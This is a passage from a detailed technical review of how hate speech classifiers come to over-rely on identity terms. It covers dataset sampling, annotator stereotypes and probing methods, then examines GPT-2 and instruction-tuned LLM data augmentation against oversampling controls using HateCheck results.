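| Waseem | biased | 16,165 | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | biased | 15,000 | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Abuse without abusive words, such as a negative stereotype in polite language, is harder to detect, and classifier scores mostly fall as its share rises. The exception is the Waseem dataset, where the classifier scored 80.5 even though fewer than half of the abusive posts contain a known abusive word.

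Wiegand and colleagues attribute the high score to the topics in the data. The dataset contains many tweets, often sexist, about whether women are fit to be football commentators. The words most closely associated with abuse by PMI include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta dataset, also from Twitter, the top-ranked words are swear words and insults.

They then applied the Waseem classifier to 500 random new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, but a manual check found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive. This case is easier to interpret than one involving identity terms because neither word is a plausible sign of abuse. When they removed 25 such topic words from the dataset, the classifier's score on the dataset's own posts fell from 80.5 to 74.7.

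A few prolific authors can also create a link. In the Waseem dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on this dataset may therefore learn to treat one person's vocabulary and favourite topics as signs of racism.

The six datasets differ in platform, annotators and sampling, so the comparison can't show how much of the problem comes from sampling. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) describes over-reliance on identity terms as especially common in datasets built by keyword search, but says it also occurs in others. The studies it cites for the general problem include *Systematic keyword and bias analyses in hate speech detection* by De la Peña Sarracén and Rosso (2023).

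### Identity terms without keyword sampling

Ramponi and Tonelli chose four datasets whose creators had avoided keyword searches. The posts came from Reddit, Twitter, the lightly moderated network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Identity terms still ranked high among the items most closely tied to hate. "Gay" and "women" were in the top ten on Reddit, and names of religious and racial groups filled most of the top ten on Gab and Stormfront. The Gab posts were a purely random sample, so search terms cannot have produced the link there. Hateful posts on Gab named certain groups more often than other posts did.

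Before their annotators sorted the 200 top items, Ramponi and Tonelli scaled each item's score to the same range on every platform and averaged the four results. This moved down items that signalled hate on only one site, such as "RT", the mark of a retweet. The annotators saw each item in five sample posts and decided whether it was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority identity. The answers gave four categories:

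- offensive or stereotyping names for a group, including reclaimed slurs
- other words that fit hateful posts, such as swear words, "kill" and "idiots"
- spurious identity words, such as "muslim", "woman" and "gay"
- other spurious words, such as "people", "country" and "kids"

The first two categories are what Ramponi and Tonelli call authentic artifacts. They expect these words to help detect hate on any platform.

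Next they trained a BERT classifier on each platform and measured its false positive rate on texts containing spurious identity words. They trained a second version on posts in which a single placeholder replaced all those words, but kept the original words in the test posts.

| Training platform | Same platform | Same platform, masked | Other three platforms | Other three, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
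| Reddit | 11.3% | 7.5% | 9.6–19.8% | 6.6–10.1% |
| Twitter | 11.0% | 5.4% | 29.9–41.7% | 11.6–24.1% |
| Gab | 31.4% | 13.6% | 10.0–37.7% | 3.2–15.0% |
| Stormfront | 15.7% | 9.9% | 5.6–25.6% | 4.3–18.3% |

Masking the identity words lowered the rate in all 16 combinations of training and test platform. This is stronger evidence than a word count, because Ramponi and Tonelli changed the training data and saw the errors change. Masking the other spurious words had mixed effects, so the improvement doesn't come from hiding just any frequent word. Deleting the identity words usually helped less than masking them. Ramponi and Tonelli suspect that the classifier shifts a deleted word's weight onto the neighbouring words.

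A developer who checks only the top of the PMI list could easily miss the problem. No identity term was in Twitter's top ten, yet the classifier trained on the Twitter data flagged 41.7% of the harmless Gab posts containing spurious identity words.

### Annotators and their labels

Human labels can also link identity terms to toxicity if annotators judge the same hostility differently depending on the group it targets. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, tested this in three studies.

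In the first, 857 American adults rated a typical member of eight groups, including women, Muslims, immigrants and liberals. Ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness gave a warmth score, and a rating of intelligence gave a competence score. The participants then labelled 56 Gab posts, seven about each group. For every extra point of competence a participant gave a group on the eight-point scale, they gave 3% more hate labels to posts about that group, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants were about 25% lower. Warmth had no significant effect. Earlier annotators had disagreed strongly about these posts, so the effect may be smaller for clear cases.

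Participants were less likely to see hate in posts about groups they looked down on. This prejudice would weaken the link between those groups' names and the toxic label, although one might expect it to do the opposite.

In the second study, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Gab Hate Corpus, which holds 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. They measured stereotypes in text instead of asking people. Using word vectors from English Wikipedia, which represent each word as numbers based on the words that appear near it, they calculated how close each group's name was to lists of words for warmth and competence. Posts about groups with low competence scores were more likely to be labelled hate by a majority of their annotators, and annotators disagreed more about these posts.

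Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give two possible reasons for the reversal. The trained annotators, mostly young, educated and liberal, may have been more alert to hate against marginalised groups. Or the site may contain more hate against them, whereas the first study used the same number of posts for each group. The corpus alone can't settle this, because it has no independent record of which posts are hateful.

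In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier 100 times each on random portions of the corpus. All three produced more false positives for groups with low warmth and competence scores, and the association was stronger for competence. The BERT version wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". Some terms were very rare (the rarest appeared in 13 predictions over all 100 runs), so the extreme rates are unreliable. The pattern across groups is consistent with the classifiers having absorbed stereotypes, but also with their having learned which groups the site's users attack most.

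The definition of the label also matters, and *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) points out that the field has no agreed definition. The labels that Yin and Zubiaga list for the Kaggle dataset cover obscenity, threats and insults as well as identity-based hate. Even the label "hate speech" can mean different things in different datasets. In a comparison that Yin and Zubiaga review, the "hate speech" posts in one Twitter dataset were close in vocabulary to Kaggle's "identity hate" but far from those in the Waseem dataset.

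A broad label should weaken the link, since an insult aimed at one person often names no group. How much it does so depends on how many such insults the dataset contains and how often its harmless posts mention groups, so merging labels is not a reliable fix.

### Hate against different groups

Classifiers trained on hate against one group are poor at recognising hate against another. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) built a corpus for each of ten groups, drawing equal amounts of hate from four datasets and keeping the hateful share at 30% in each corpus. They trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on one group's corpus and tested it on the others. F1 for the hateful class often fell from over 70 to below 40.

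Transfer was better between groups of the same kind, such as two religions or two ethnic groups. It was especially poor from race and religion to gender and sexuality. Whether a group holds social power mattered less.

A classifier that had learned to recognize hostility in general should have done better, but the result doesn't prove that the classifiers relied on group names. Yoder and colleagues found that the words typical of hate against a group often refer to stereotypes, past oppression or current social movements, and a classifier trained on misogyny gets no examples of antisemitic stereotypes. Differences in corpus size may also have contributed, since the training corpus for women had 27,960 posts and the one for Christians had 1,816. F1 for the hateful class also doesn't isolate false positives on benign identity mentions.

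Results depend on the dataset even for a single kind of identity. Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu (2024), in *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, tested six text representations with six types of classifier and found that bias linked to identity terms varied between datasets.

### Probing a trained classifier

Counting words shows what a classifier could have learned. To find out what it did learn, Balkır and colleagues altered sentences and watched the predictions, which gave them the necessity and sufficiency scores. Their procedure for a word such as "women" has five steps:

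1. Take an explicitly hateful HateCheck sentence, such as "I hate women", that the classifier correctly flags.
2. Blank out a random set of words and let a version of GPT-2 fill each gap with one to seven tokens (words or parts of words).
3. Run the classifier on the new sentence, and repeat until there are about 100 altered sentences for each word.
4. For necessity, use the sentences that lost "women" and average the change in the prediction. If k words were replaced, the sentence has a weight of 1/k, so small edits count most.
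5. For sufficiency, use the sentences that kept "women" and compare the average prediction with a baseline. If k of n words were replaced, the weight is 1/(n − k), so the sentences that retain little except "women" count most.

Balkır and colleagues trained the gap-filling model only on neutral posts because an ordinary language model might write something hostile around "Muslims". The classifier would then be right to flag the result, but the name would wrongly appear sufficient to trigger the flag. Their model usually wrote inoffensive text, even in sentences that were originally hate speech.

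In a classifier trained on the hate labels of the Founta dataset, the flagging of "These women disgust me so much" depended on both "women" (necessity 0.99) and "disgust" (0.96). When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" dropped to 0.20 and the sufficiency of "Muslims" was 1, so the classifier still flagged the sentence almost regardless of what was said about Muslims.

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers, using narrow hate labels and broader abuse labels from each of three datasets. They compared the sufficiency scores with the share of neutral and positive HateCheck statements that each classifier flagged.

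| Training labels | Sufficiency, "women" | Harmless statements flagged, women | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | Harmless statements flagged, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

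Within each group, higher sufficiency generally went with more errors. The score is less useful for comparing groups, since 0.71 for "women" corresponded to an error rate of 36% and 0.74 for "Muslims" to 78%. The samples are also small, so a single sentence accounts for 2%. Some of the agreement between sufficiency and errors is to be expected, because a sufficiency score already measures what the classifier does when the name appears in otherwise neutral text, and the harmless statements test nearly the same thing with sentences written by people.

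Still, the scores showed differences that a more common method missed. SHAP, which gives each word one number for its contribution to a prediction, gave "Muslims" similar scores in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37). Yet the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless statements about Muslims, while the Davidson classifier flagged 22%. A single importance score can't show whether a classifier flags text because of the name alone or only when the name appears with other evidence.

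The six classifiers also allow a comparison between a broad label, abuse, and a narrower one, hate. Necessity was lower with the abuse label in five of six comparisons, as expected if abuse need not concern a group. The effect on false positives varied by dataset. For statements about Muslims, the abuse label reduced them sharply with the Davidson data, made no difference with the Founta data and increased them with the Vidgen data.

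### When an identity term is a fair clue

Identity terms carry some real information about hate. Masking them lowered macro-F1 in 14 of Ramponi and Tonelli's 16 combinations, by as much as 6.1 points when a classifier trained on Reddit was tested on Stormfront. A developer could reasonably object that masking discards evidence, especially on a forum where many posts that name a group attack it.

Ramponi and Tonelli accept the lower score and argue that it reflects how well a fairer classifier really performs. Part of the original score came from treating group names as evidence of hate. Wiegand and colleagues' football test adds a practical reason for caution, since a link that improves scores within one dataset can cause hundreds of errors outside it.

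Balkır and colleagues want the name to be necessary but not sufficient, and a classifier can fail either condition. The Founta abuse classifier, which had the lowest necessity scores, flagged 37% of hostile statements about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." The Vidgen hate classifier, which had the highest necessity scores, flagged none of these statements but flagged 82% of the harmless statements about Muslims.

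All the classifiers in these studies were trained on posts written by people, so we can't tell from their errors what happens when synthetic data is added to the training set. A generator given the Warner dataset would start from four abusive mentions of "Jew" for every harmless one, and the text it produces could have a different ratio.

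## The 2023 experiment: small datasets extended with GPT-2

In 2020 and 2021, three teams reported that text written by GPT-2 helped classifiers find offensive or hateful posts. They judged success by overall scores. Casula and Tonelli also wanted to know whether the gains held up across datasets and whether the generated text made classifiers more likely to flag posts because they contain certain words.

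### The earlier case for generated text

Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, reported the largest experiment of the three. They used five hate speech datasets of 6,000 to 53,000 posts. For each dataset, they trained one copy of GPT-2 on the hateful posts and another on the harmless ones, then used each copy to generate short posts. Of the generated posts meant to be hateful, they kept only those that a BERT classifier labeled hateful with at least 70% confidence, which removed about two thirds. They added up to 240,000 generated posts, half of them hateful, to the gold data and trained three classifiers on the combined set: BERT, RoBERTa (a similar model trained on about ten times more text) and the smaller ALBERT.

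The main score was F1 for the hateful class, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. With 240,000 generated posts, F1 rose by an average of 10.1% for BERT, 13.2% for RoBERTa and 3.1% for ALBERT. Most of the gain came from recall. On one dataset, BERT's recall rose from 53.5 to 87.9, while its precision fell only from 69.6 to 68.3. On average, adding 10,000 generated posts helped more than adding all the human-labelled posts from the other four datasets.

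Wullach and colleagues attribute these gains to hateful words that occurred a few times in the gold data and many more times in the generated posts, which gave the classifier "more distinctive lexical statistics to learn from". A neutral group name that mostly appears in hateful posts could become more distinctive of hate in the same way. Steady precision does not rule this out, because the test posts came from the same collections as the training posts and had the same skews. One of the five collections was the Waseem dataset, where Wiegand and colleagues had already traced high scores partly to words about football. Wullach and colleagues also had no oversampling control, so their results can't separate the benefit of new wording from the benefit of repetition.

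Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020), in *A little goes a long way*, did include that control. They started with 25 threats and 7,955 other comments from the Kaggle dataset. A small version of GPT-2, trained on the 25 threats, generated 475 more, and they labelled all of these as threats without filtering them. For comparison, they made 20 copies of each real threat. They tested both methods and six others on BERT and three simpler classifiers, and repeated everything 30 times.

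GPT-2 gave the best macro-F1 of the eight methods on the three simpler classifiers. On BERT, even plain copying had a higher macro-F1 than GPT-2 (0.70 against 0.62). BERT detected more of the real threats when trained with generated threats than with copies (62% against 36%), but only 15% of the comments it flagged were threats, compared with 49% after copying. Part of this gap depends on the threshold. Juuti and colleagues flagged every comment with a score above 0.5, but across all thresholds, GPT-2 gave a higher AUC than copying (0.964 against 0.898).

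They repeated the test with 75 comments labelled as identity hate, which bears more directly on identity terms. BERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.75 with copying and 0.65 with GPT-2. After training with generated text, its precision was 0.22, so nearly four in five of the comments it flagged were not identity hate. GPT-2 wrote only for the hateful class, so every generated comment that mentioned a group was labelled hateful. Copying also adds mentions only to that class, yet precision after copying was 0.52. The difference could come from over-reliance on group names or from wrong labels, since Juuti and colleagues warn that human annotators might not have judged all of GPT-2's text to be toxic. Counting the group names in the wrongly flagged comments would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

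Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Data Boost*, steered GPT-2 while it wrote instead of training it on the gold data. At each step, a reward pushed the next word towards a list of words typical of the desired class, and a penalty kept the text close to what GPT-2 would have written anyway. They scored how typical a word x is of a class c as

S(x, c) = √[ (n_xc / n_x) · (n_xc / n_c) ]

where n_xc is the number of times the word occurs in the class, n_x is its count in all classes and n_c is the total number of words in the class. For offence detection, the 1,000 words with the highest scores made up the list.

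This formula cannot distinguish an insult from a neutral identity term. In the worked example, an identity term occurs 40 times in toxic posts and 10 times in benign ones. If the toxic posts contain 10,000 words, the term scores √(0.8 × 0.004) = 0.057. An insult that occurs 19 times in toxic posts and once in benign ones scores only √(0.95 × 0.0019) = 0.042, because it is rarer. If the identity term makes the list, the reward makes GPT-2 more likely to use it in new toxic posts, so the method can strengthen the link between the term and toxicity.

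The benefit shrank quickly as the gold data grew. When Liu and colleagues added generated text to 1% of a four-class tweet dataset, about 1,000 tweets, BERT's macro-F1 rose from 38.9 to 51.3. When they started with 20% of the dataset and added an equal amount of generated text, it rose from 71.6 to 72.0.

### How Casula and Tonelli set up their test

They chose four English datasets that differ in difficulty and content:

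- AGREEMENT has more than 10,000 tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US elections and Covid-19, including many on which annotators disagreed.
- FOUNTA has about 100,000 tweets. Casula and Tonelli merged its "hateful" and "abusive" labels into one offensive class.
- SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, has 40,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit and Stormfront, with hate against many different groups.
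- OLID has 14,100 tweets labelled as offensive or not. Its test posts come from SOLID, a later dataset with the same labelling rules.

From each dataset they drew either 500 or 2,000 gold examples, half of them offensive. They kept 100 of the smaller sample and 200 of the larger one for validation, leaving 400 or 1,800 for training. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on these examples in four ways. In three, a single generator learned both classes, with the label given as a tag before each post, as a short sentence before it, or as the answer to a question after it. The fourth used a separate generator for each label, as Wullach and colleagues had done.

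Each set-up produced 6,000 texts, and Casula and Tonelli picked 2,000 at random from those that passed classifier filtering. If fewer than 2,000 passed, they used some texts more than once, according to Casula's doctoral thesis, *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* (2024). They ran every condition ten times with both BERT and RoBERTa.

The oversampling control replaced the 2,000 generated examples with repeated gold examples. With the smaller gold set, each example appeared about six times. The control also corrects for the length of training. Every classifier went through its training set three times in batches of 32, which meant about 39 weight updates for 400 examples and 225 for 2,400. A classifier trained on the extended set could therefore do better than one trained on gold data alone simply because it had trained for longer.

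Casula and Tonelli read 320 generated examples and found that some were poor. Generators given a label tag often wrote strings of special characters, and the separate generators often wrote text that didn't resemble the dataset. One example that passed the filter as offensive was a row of question marks. The two set-ups that expressed the label in ordinary language produced the most realistic posts.

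### Unreliable gains in F1

The table shows macro-F1 for RoBERTa on each dataset's own test posts. The last column gives the lowest and highest results among the four generation set-ups. For 2,000 gold examples, this range also includes results with a stricter filter, which required 70% confidence.

| Dataset | Gold examples | No augmentation | Oversampling | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
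| AGREEMENT | 500 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 69.2–71.6 |
| FOUNTA | 500 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 90.9–91.3 |
| SBIC | 500 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 76.2–77.1 |
| OLID | 500 | 79.7 | 86.5 | 83.8–85.5 |
| AGREEMENT | 2,000 | 77.0 | 76.1 | 76.6–77.3 |
| FOUNTA | 2,000 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.0–91.5 |
| SBIC | 2,000 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.1–81.4 |
| OLID | 2,000 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 89.1–89.7 |

With 500 gold examples, generated text raised the score on every dataset, but oversampling raised it further on three of the four. With BERT, oversampling beat every generation set-up on all four datasets. With 2,000 gold examples, generated text barely changed the scores and oversampling lowered them slightly.

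Results on other datasets' test posts were just as uneven. Classifiers trained on 500 AGREEMENT tweets and tested on FOUNTA improved from 80.5 to between 85.9 and 87.2. Those trained on FOUNTA and tested on AGREEMENT started at 68.3 and ended between 66.0 and 68.8. With 2,000 gold examples, RoBERTa improved by a statistically significant amount only when trained on AGREEMENT and tested on SBIC. No way of conditioning the generator was consistently best.

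Oversampling also helped on other datasets, which is surprising because repetition would normally tie a classifier more closely to its own training posts. Casula and Tonelli suspect that the datasets share superficial clues, such as particular words linked to offensiveness, and that repetition strengthens them. If so, some of the higher scores come from shortcuts.

### Identity terms in the generated text

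Casula and Tonelli ranked words and word fragments by their association with the offensive class to look for amplification in the data. They used the PMI-based method of Ramponi and Tonelli and published the top eleven terms for each dataset and set-up. Identity terms are most prominent in SBIC. The table shows their ranks in SBIC's gold data and in the text each set-up generated from 500 gold examples. Ranks start at 0, and a dash means the term fell outside the top eleven.

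| Term | Gold data | Label as a tag | Label in a sentence | Label as an answer | One generator per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| white | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| women | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Jew | 9 | – | – | – | – |
| girl | 12 | – | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| gay | 14 | – | – | – | 8 |
| woman | 29 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

"Woman" rose in rank in all four set-ups, from 29th to as high as first. "Girl" rose from 12th to second when the generator learned the label as an answer. "Black" already ranked first in the gold data, so it could not rise, and "Jew" dropped out of the top eleven in all four set-ups. With 2,000 gold examples, "woman" rose from 15th to between third and ninth in three set-ups and stayed outside the top eleven in the fourth.

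Rank is a weak measure of amplification. A term can rise because the words above it have become less informative, even if its own link to the label hasn't changed. "Black" could have become a much stronger clue, or a weaker one, while staying first. Casula and Tonelli did not publish PMI values for these terms, which would have shown how much each association changed. The ranks do show that the generators did not simply reproduce the associations in the gold data.

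Other changes in the rankings relate to the quality of the generated text. In the SBIC runs with label tags and 2,000 gold examples, the marker that separated the tag from the post leaked into the output and became the second strongest sign of offensiveness. The word "offensive" rose from 763rd to 5th, and a common swear word from 10,203rd to 3rd. The rise of "woman" is harder to interpret when items ranked so low could climb so far.

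The other datasets' lists contain few identity terms. FOUNTA's lists consist mainly of swear words and insults, in line with what Wiegand and colleagues had found. In OLID, "women" rose from rank 97 to rank 10 with separate generators and 500 gold examples. With 2,000 gold examples, "liberals" rose from rank 11 to rank 0 in three of the four set-ups.

### Errors on HateCheck

Casula and Tonelli then tested the RoBERTa classifiers on the HateCheck sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests of harmless text, and on sentences of plain hate such as "I hate immigrants". Each cell gives the result without augmentation, then with oversampling, then the range across the four generation set-ups.

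| Dataset | Gold examples | Neutral identity statements | Positive identity statements | Negated hate | Explicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGREEMENT | 500 | 98 / 98 / 98–99 | 98 / 98 / 97–99 | 90 / 87 / 84–88 | 22 / 19 / 17–26 |
| FOUNTA | 500 | 100 / 88 / 92–96 | 100 / 84 / 91–95 | 76 / 34 / 42–63 | 53 / 79 / 61–77 |
| SBIC | 500 | 37 / 36 / 35–44 | 36 / 34 / 38–42 | 17 / 12 / 13–21 | 71 / 80 / 71–82 |
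| OLID | 500 | 96 / 88 / 86–94 | 92 / 93 / 88–92 | 43 / 30 / 28–44 | 77 / 82 / 82–93 |
| AGREEMENT | 2,000 | 99 / 96 / 97–99 | 99 / 97 / 97–98 | 86 / 78 / 83–88 | 7 / 20 / 7–12 |
| FOUNTA | 2,000 | 82 / 78 / 75–85 | 79 / 73 / 73–82 | 22 / 19 / 20–25 | 91 / 89 / 89–91 |
| SBIC | 2,000 | 52 / 36 / 33–50 | 37 / 22 / 27–35 | 9 / 8 / 6–13 | 87 / 88 / 79–91 |
| OLID | 2,000 | 86 / 77 / 71–82 | 95 / 86 / 85–93 | 22 / 22 / 17–25 | 93 / 89 / 86–95 |

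Casula and Tonelli concluded that classifiers trained on augmented data tend to do worse on harmless sentences with identity terms and slurs, and better where such words help them detect hate speech. They took this as a sign that augmentation makes classifiers rely too heavily on these words.

In most comparisons, the figures support the observation about errors. For neutral identity statements, there are 32 comparisons between generated text and gold data alone (four datasets, two sizes and four set-ups). Accuracy fell in 20, stayed the same in 5 and rose in 7. It also fell in 21 of 32 comparisons for positive statements and in 22 of 32 for negated hate. The exceptions follow no simple pattern. With 500 SBIC posts, all four set-ups improved accuracy on positive statements, and with 2,000 FOUNTA posts, two set-ups improved it on both neutral and positive statements.

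The AGREEMENT rows are weak evidence about over-reliance on identity terms, because these classifiers flagged very little text. They flagged almost no neutral statements, but they also missed at least 74% of explicit hate. SiftNinja produced few false alarms in the original HateCheck trials for the same reason.

The comparison with oversampling considerably weakens the case against generated text. On neutral statements, generation gave better accuracy than oversampling in 23 of the 32 comparisons, equal accuracy in 3 and worse accuracy in 6. With 500 FOUNTA posts, for instance, oversampling cut accuracy from 100% to 88%, while generated text left it at 92% or higher. Results on the other two harmless tests were almost the same. Much of the increase in errors would therefore probably have occurred without any language model. With 500 gold examples, oversampling also improved results on hateful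 sentences that use slurs at least as much as any generation set-up did. Casula and Tonelli saw improvement on that test as further evidence of reliance on particular words.

Some classifiers also became more likely to flag sentences in general. With 500 FOUNTA posts, the gold-only classifier caught only 53% of explicit hate, which suggests that it had learned little in 39 updates. Longer training on either kind of extended set made it flag more hateful sentences and more harmless ones. Accuracy also fell on HateCheck's hostile statements about objects, where reliance on identity terms can't explain the errors because the statements name no group. It fell from 61% to between 47 and 58% with generated text, and to 49% with oversampling. For OLID, it fell from 39% to between 20 and 32% with generated text, and to 23% with oversampling.

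With 2,000 SBIC posts, the change was more specific to groups. Accuracy on neutral statements fell from 52% to 34% when the generator learned the label in a sentence, and to 33% when it learned the label as an answer. In these two set-ups, results on explicit hate and on hostile statements about objects changed by only a few points. Oversampling lowered accuracy on neutral statements almost as much, to 36%, so what looks like amplification in the classifier may not come from the generated text.

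The best evidence that generated text itself did harm comes from OLID with a separate generator for each label. With 2,000 gold examples, accuracy on neutral statements was 71%, compared with 77% after oversampling and 86% with gold data alone. Accuracy was also lower than with oversampling on negated hate, and slightly lower on positive statements. The classifier had not simply become stricter, because its accuracy on explicit hate (94%) and on hostile statements about objects (20%) was within a point of the gold-only classifier's. Across all hateful and harmless HateCheck sentences about gay people, accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, although it rose for five of the other six groups. With 500 gold examples, accuracy was again lower than with oversampling on all three tests of harmless statements.

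However, this is the least favourable of four set-ups on one of four datasets, and some condition had to be the worst. The HateCheck tables report neither the spread across the ten runs nor any significance tests. On the neutral statements, a difference of two percentage points is only two or three sentences. The drops of 15 points or more are unlikely to be due to a few sentences, but they could reflect unusual runs, because small training sets make classifiers unstable.

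### The search for a cause

Casula and Tonelli suggest that biases GPT-2 acquired in pre-training, the first of the possible routes to amplification, could explain why some identity terms ranked higher. This is plausible because the generators introduced words that were not prominent signs of offensiveness in the gold data. But no experiment isolates the effect of pre-training, since every generator could draw on both its pre-training and the gold examples, and every text in the final training sets had passed a filter.

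The rankings also do not predict the errors. In the SBIC runs with 500 gold examples and separate generators, "woman" rose to rank 1, "women" to 3 and "gay" to 8. These are the clearest signs of amplification in the data, yet the classifier trained on that text did slightly better than the gold-only one on neutral statements (39% against 37%) and on positive ones (40% against 36%). On FOUNTA, no identity terms ranked in the top eleven, but errors on identity statements increased when the gold set was small. The HateCheck scores combine seven groups, so improvements for other groups could hide an increase in errors about women.

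Filtering alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The filter was the gold-only classifier, whose error rates are in the table. Trained on 500 SBIC posts, it wrongly flagged 63% of neutral identity statements. If it rejected the same share of generated benign mentions, it would turn a 1:1 ratio of toxic to benign mentions into 2.7:1. Trained on 500 FOUNTA posts, it flagged none, so it should have left the ratio unchanged. But accuracy on neutral statements fell in every FOUNTA set-up and rose in three of the four SBIC ones. The filter's error rates may have been different on generated posts, which are longer and messier. Comparing the texts it kept with those it rejected would show whether they were.

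Repetition is the explanation that best fits the results, since oversampling reproduced most of the damage without generated text. Repetition could also have contributed to the effect of the generated text, because GPT-2 learned from as few as 400 posts and, if it imitated them closely, its output repeated much of their content.

Casula and Tonelli advise against generation-based augmentation for this task, and against deploying classifiers trained on its output, because generation needed far more computing power than copying, its benefits were inconsistent, and it often increased errors on harmless sentences. These reasons don't require generated text to be worse than repetition. Errors on harmless sentences are also a reason not to treat oversampling as a safe alternative. With 2,000 gold examples, oversampling lowered accuracy on both kinds of identity statement for all four datasets,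 and it also lowered F1.

### Whether the result holds for current models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment using a current generator with both the oversampling control and the separate HateCheck tests. Casula later tested more recent generators, including models trained to follow instructions, but reported their HateCheck results by target group, which mixes hateful and harmless sentences. A current model would write far more coherent posts than GPT-2 and would probably not include its label markers in them. Better writing alone would not change how often it mentions each group in offensive and harmless posts.

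Researchers still generate text to train detectors. *PersonaHate* (2026) presents a large-scale system in which language models write hate speech as invented users, partly to supply this training data. The reasons given are similar to those from 2020 and 2021: existing datasets are small, tied to particular platforms and unbalanced across groups.

Better tests are also available for repeating the experiment. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) used HateCheck to examine four current language models as classifiers, without augmentation. It identified 421 sentence templates that are identical for all seven groups, 96 of them harmless. Running those 96 templates through classifiers trained on gold data alone, with oversampling, or with generated text would give each group's false positive rate, which the 2023 tables do not show.

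## Later experiments: instruction-tuned generators, paraphrase and balanced synthetic corpora

Later experiments replaced GPT-2 with models trained to follow instructions, which can paraphrase a given post or write about a named group. This gave researchers more control over how often each group appears in the synthetic data. Most of these researchers judged the result by overall scores, which make a classifier's over-reliance on identity terms hard to see.

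### Paraphrasing 30,000 posts

*Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024) used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of about 35,000 posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, 26% of which annotators had judged hateful. Llama 2 Chat, Mistral Instruct and Mixtral Instruct each paraphrased all 30,132 training posts once, and every paraphrase kept the label of its original.

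In one version of the experiment, the researchers removed only badly formatted output and near copies of the originals. In the other, they also filtered the output with a classifier. They trained RoBERTa Large five times per condition and tested it on held-out posts from the corpus and on HateCheck. The ranges in the table cover the three generators.

| Training data | Synthetic posts | Hateful share of synthetic posts | Macro-F1, same corpus | Macro-F1, HateCheck |
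|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold data alone | – | – | 0.811 | 0.386 |
| Unfiltered paraphrases alone | 28,289–29,351 | 26% | 0.754–0.772 | 0.603–0.665 |
| Filtered paraphrases alone | 20,187–22,483 | 2–4% | 0.802–0.808 | 0.346–0.371 |
| Gold data and unfiltered paraphrases | 28,289–29,351 | 26% | 0.809–0.812 | 0.558–0.619 |
| Gold data and filtered paraphrases | 20,187–22,483 | 2–4% | 0.813–0.816 | 0.451–0.464 |

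Unfiltered paraphrases greatly improved the HateCheck score, and two smaller classifiers showed the same pattern. Repetition cannot explain the gain from training only on paraphrases, because those training sets were slightly smaller than the gold data. The sets that combined paraphrases with gold data were almost twice as large as the gold data, and the experiment had no oversampling control for them.

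### Slurs out, neutral names in

Two annotators checked 1,000 paraphrases from each model, half of them based on hateful posts. Almost half of the paraphrases no longer matched their original label, mostly because a hateful post had become harmless. For instance, the paraphrase of one rude demand began "kindly halt this conduct". A few harmless posts became hateful, as when a model turned a sarcastic objection to racism into a sincere racist statement.

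More than a third of the paraphrases no longer referred to the original group. They dropped references to gender, race and sexuality more often than references to religion and disability. More than half of the posts that referred to several kinds of identity kept only one or none after paraphrasing.

Casula and colleagues also listed the ten words most typical of the hateful class for each kind of identity, using a measure based on PMI. In the original posts about gender, all ten were swear words or insults. In Mixtral's paraphrases, the list began with "woman", "women" and "person". For sexuality, "homosexual" came first and "gay" rose from eighth to fourth. Slurs no longer appeared on any list. The list for religion changed less, since "jews" and "muslims" were already on it for the original posts.

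This resembles the slur replacement in the theoretical example. The lists are good evidence of a stronger link in the data for words such as "woman", but they give only ranks, so the size of the change is unknown. Safety training is a plausible cause of the softening but probably not the only one, because Mistral and Mixtral also softened the posts and have no official moderation mechanism.

For sexuality, the words most typical of Llama's "hateful" paraphrases included "respect", "respectful" and "lgbtq". The annotators found that 14% of Llama's outputs were refusals or descriptions of the post instead of paraphrases, compared with 11% for Mistral and 5% for Mixtral. If a model responds to a hateful post with a plea for respect and the plea keeps the post's hateful label, the classifier is trained to flag counter-speech.

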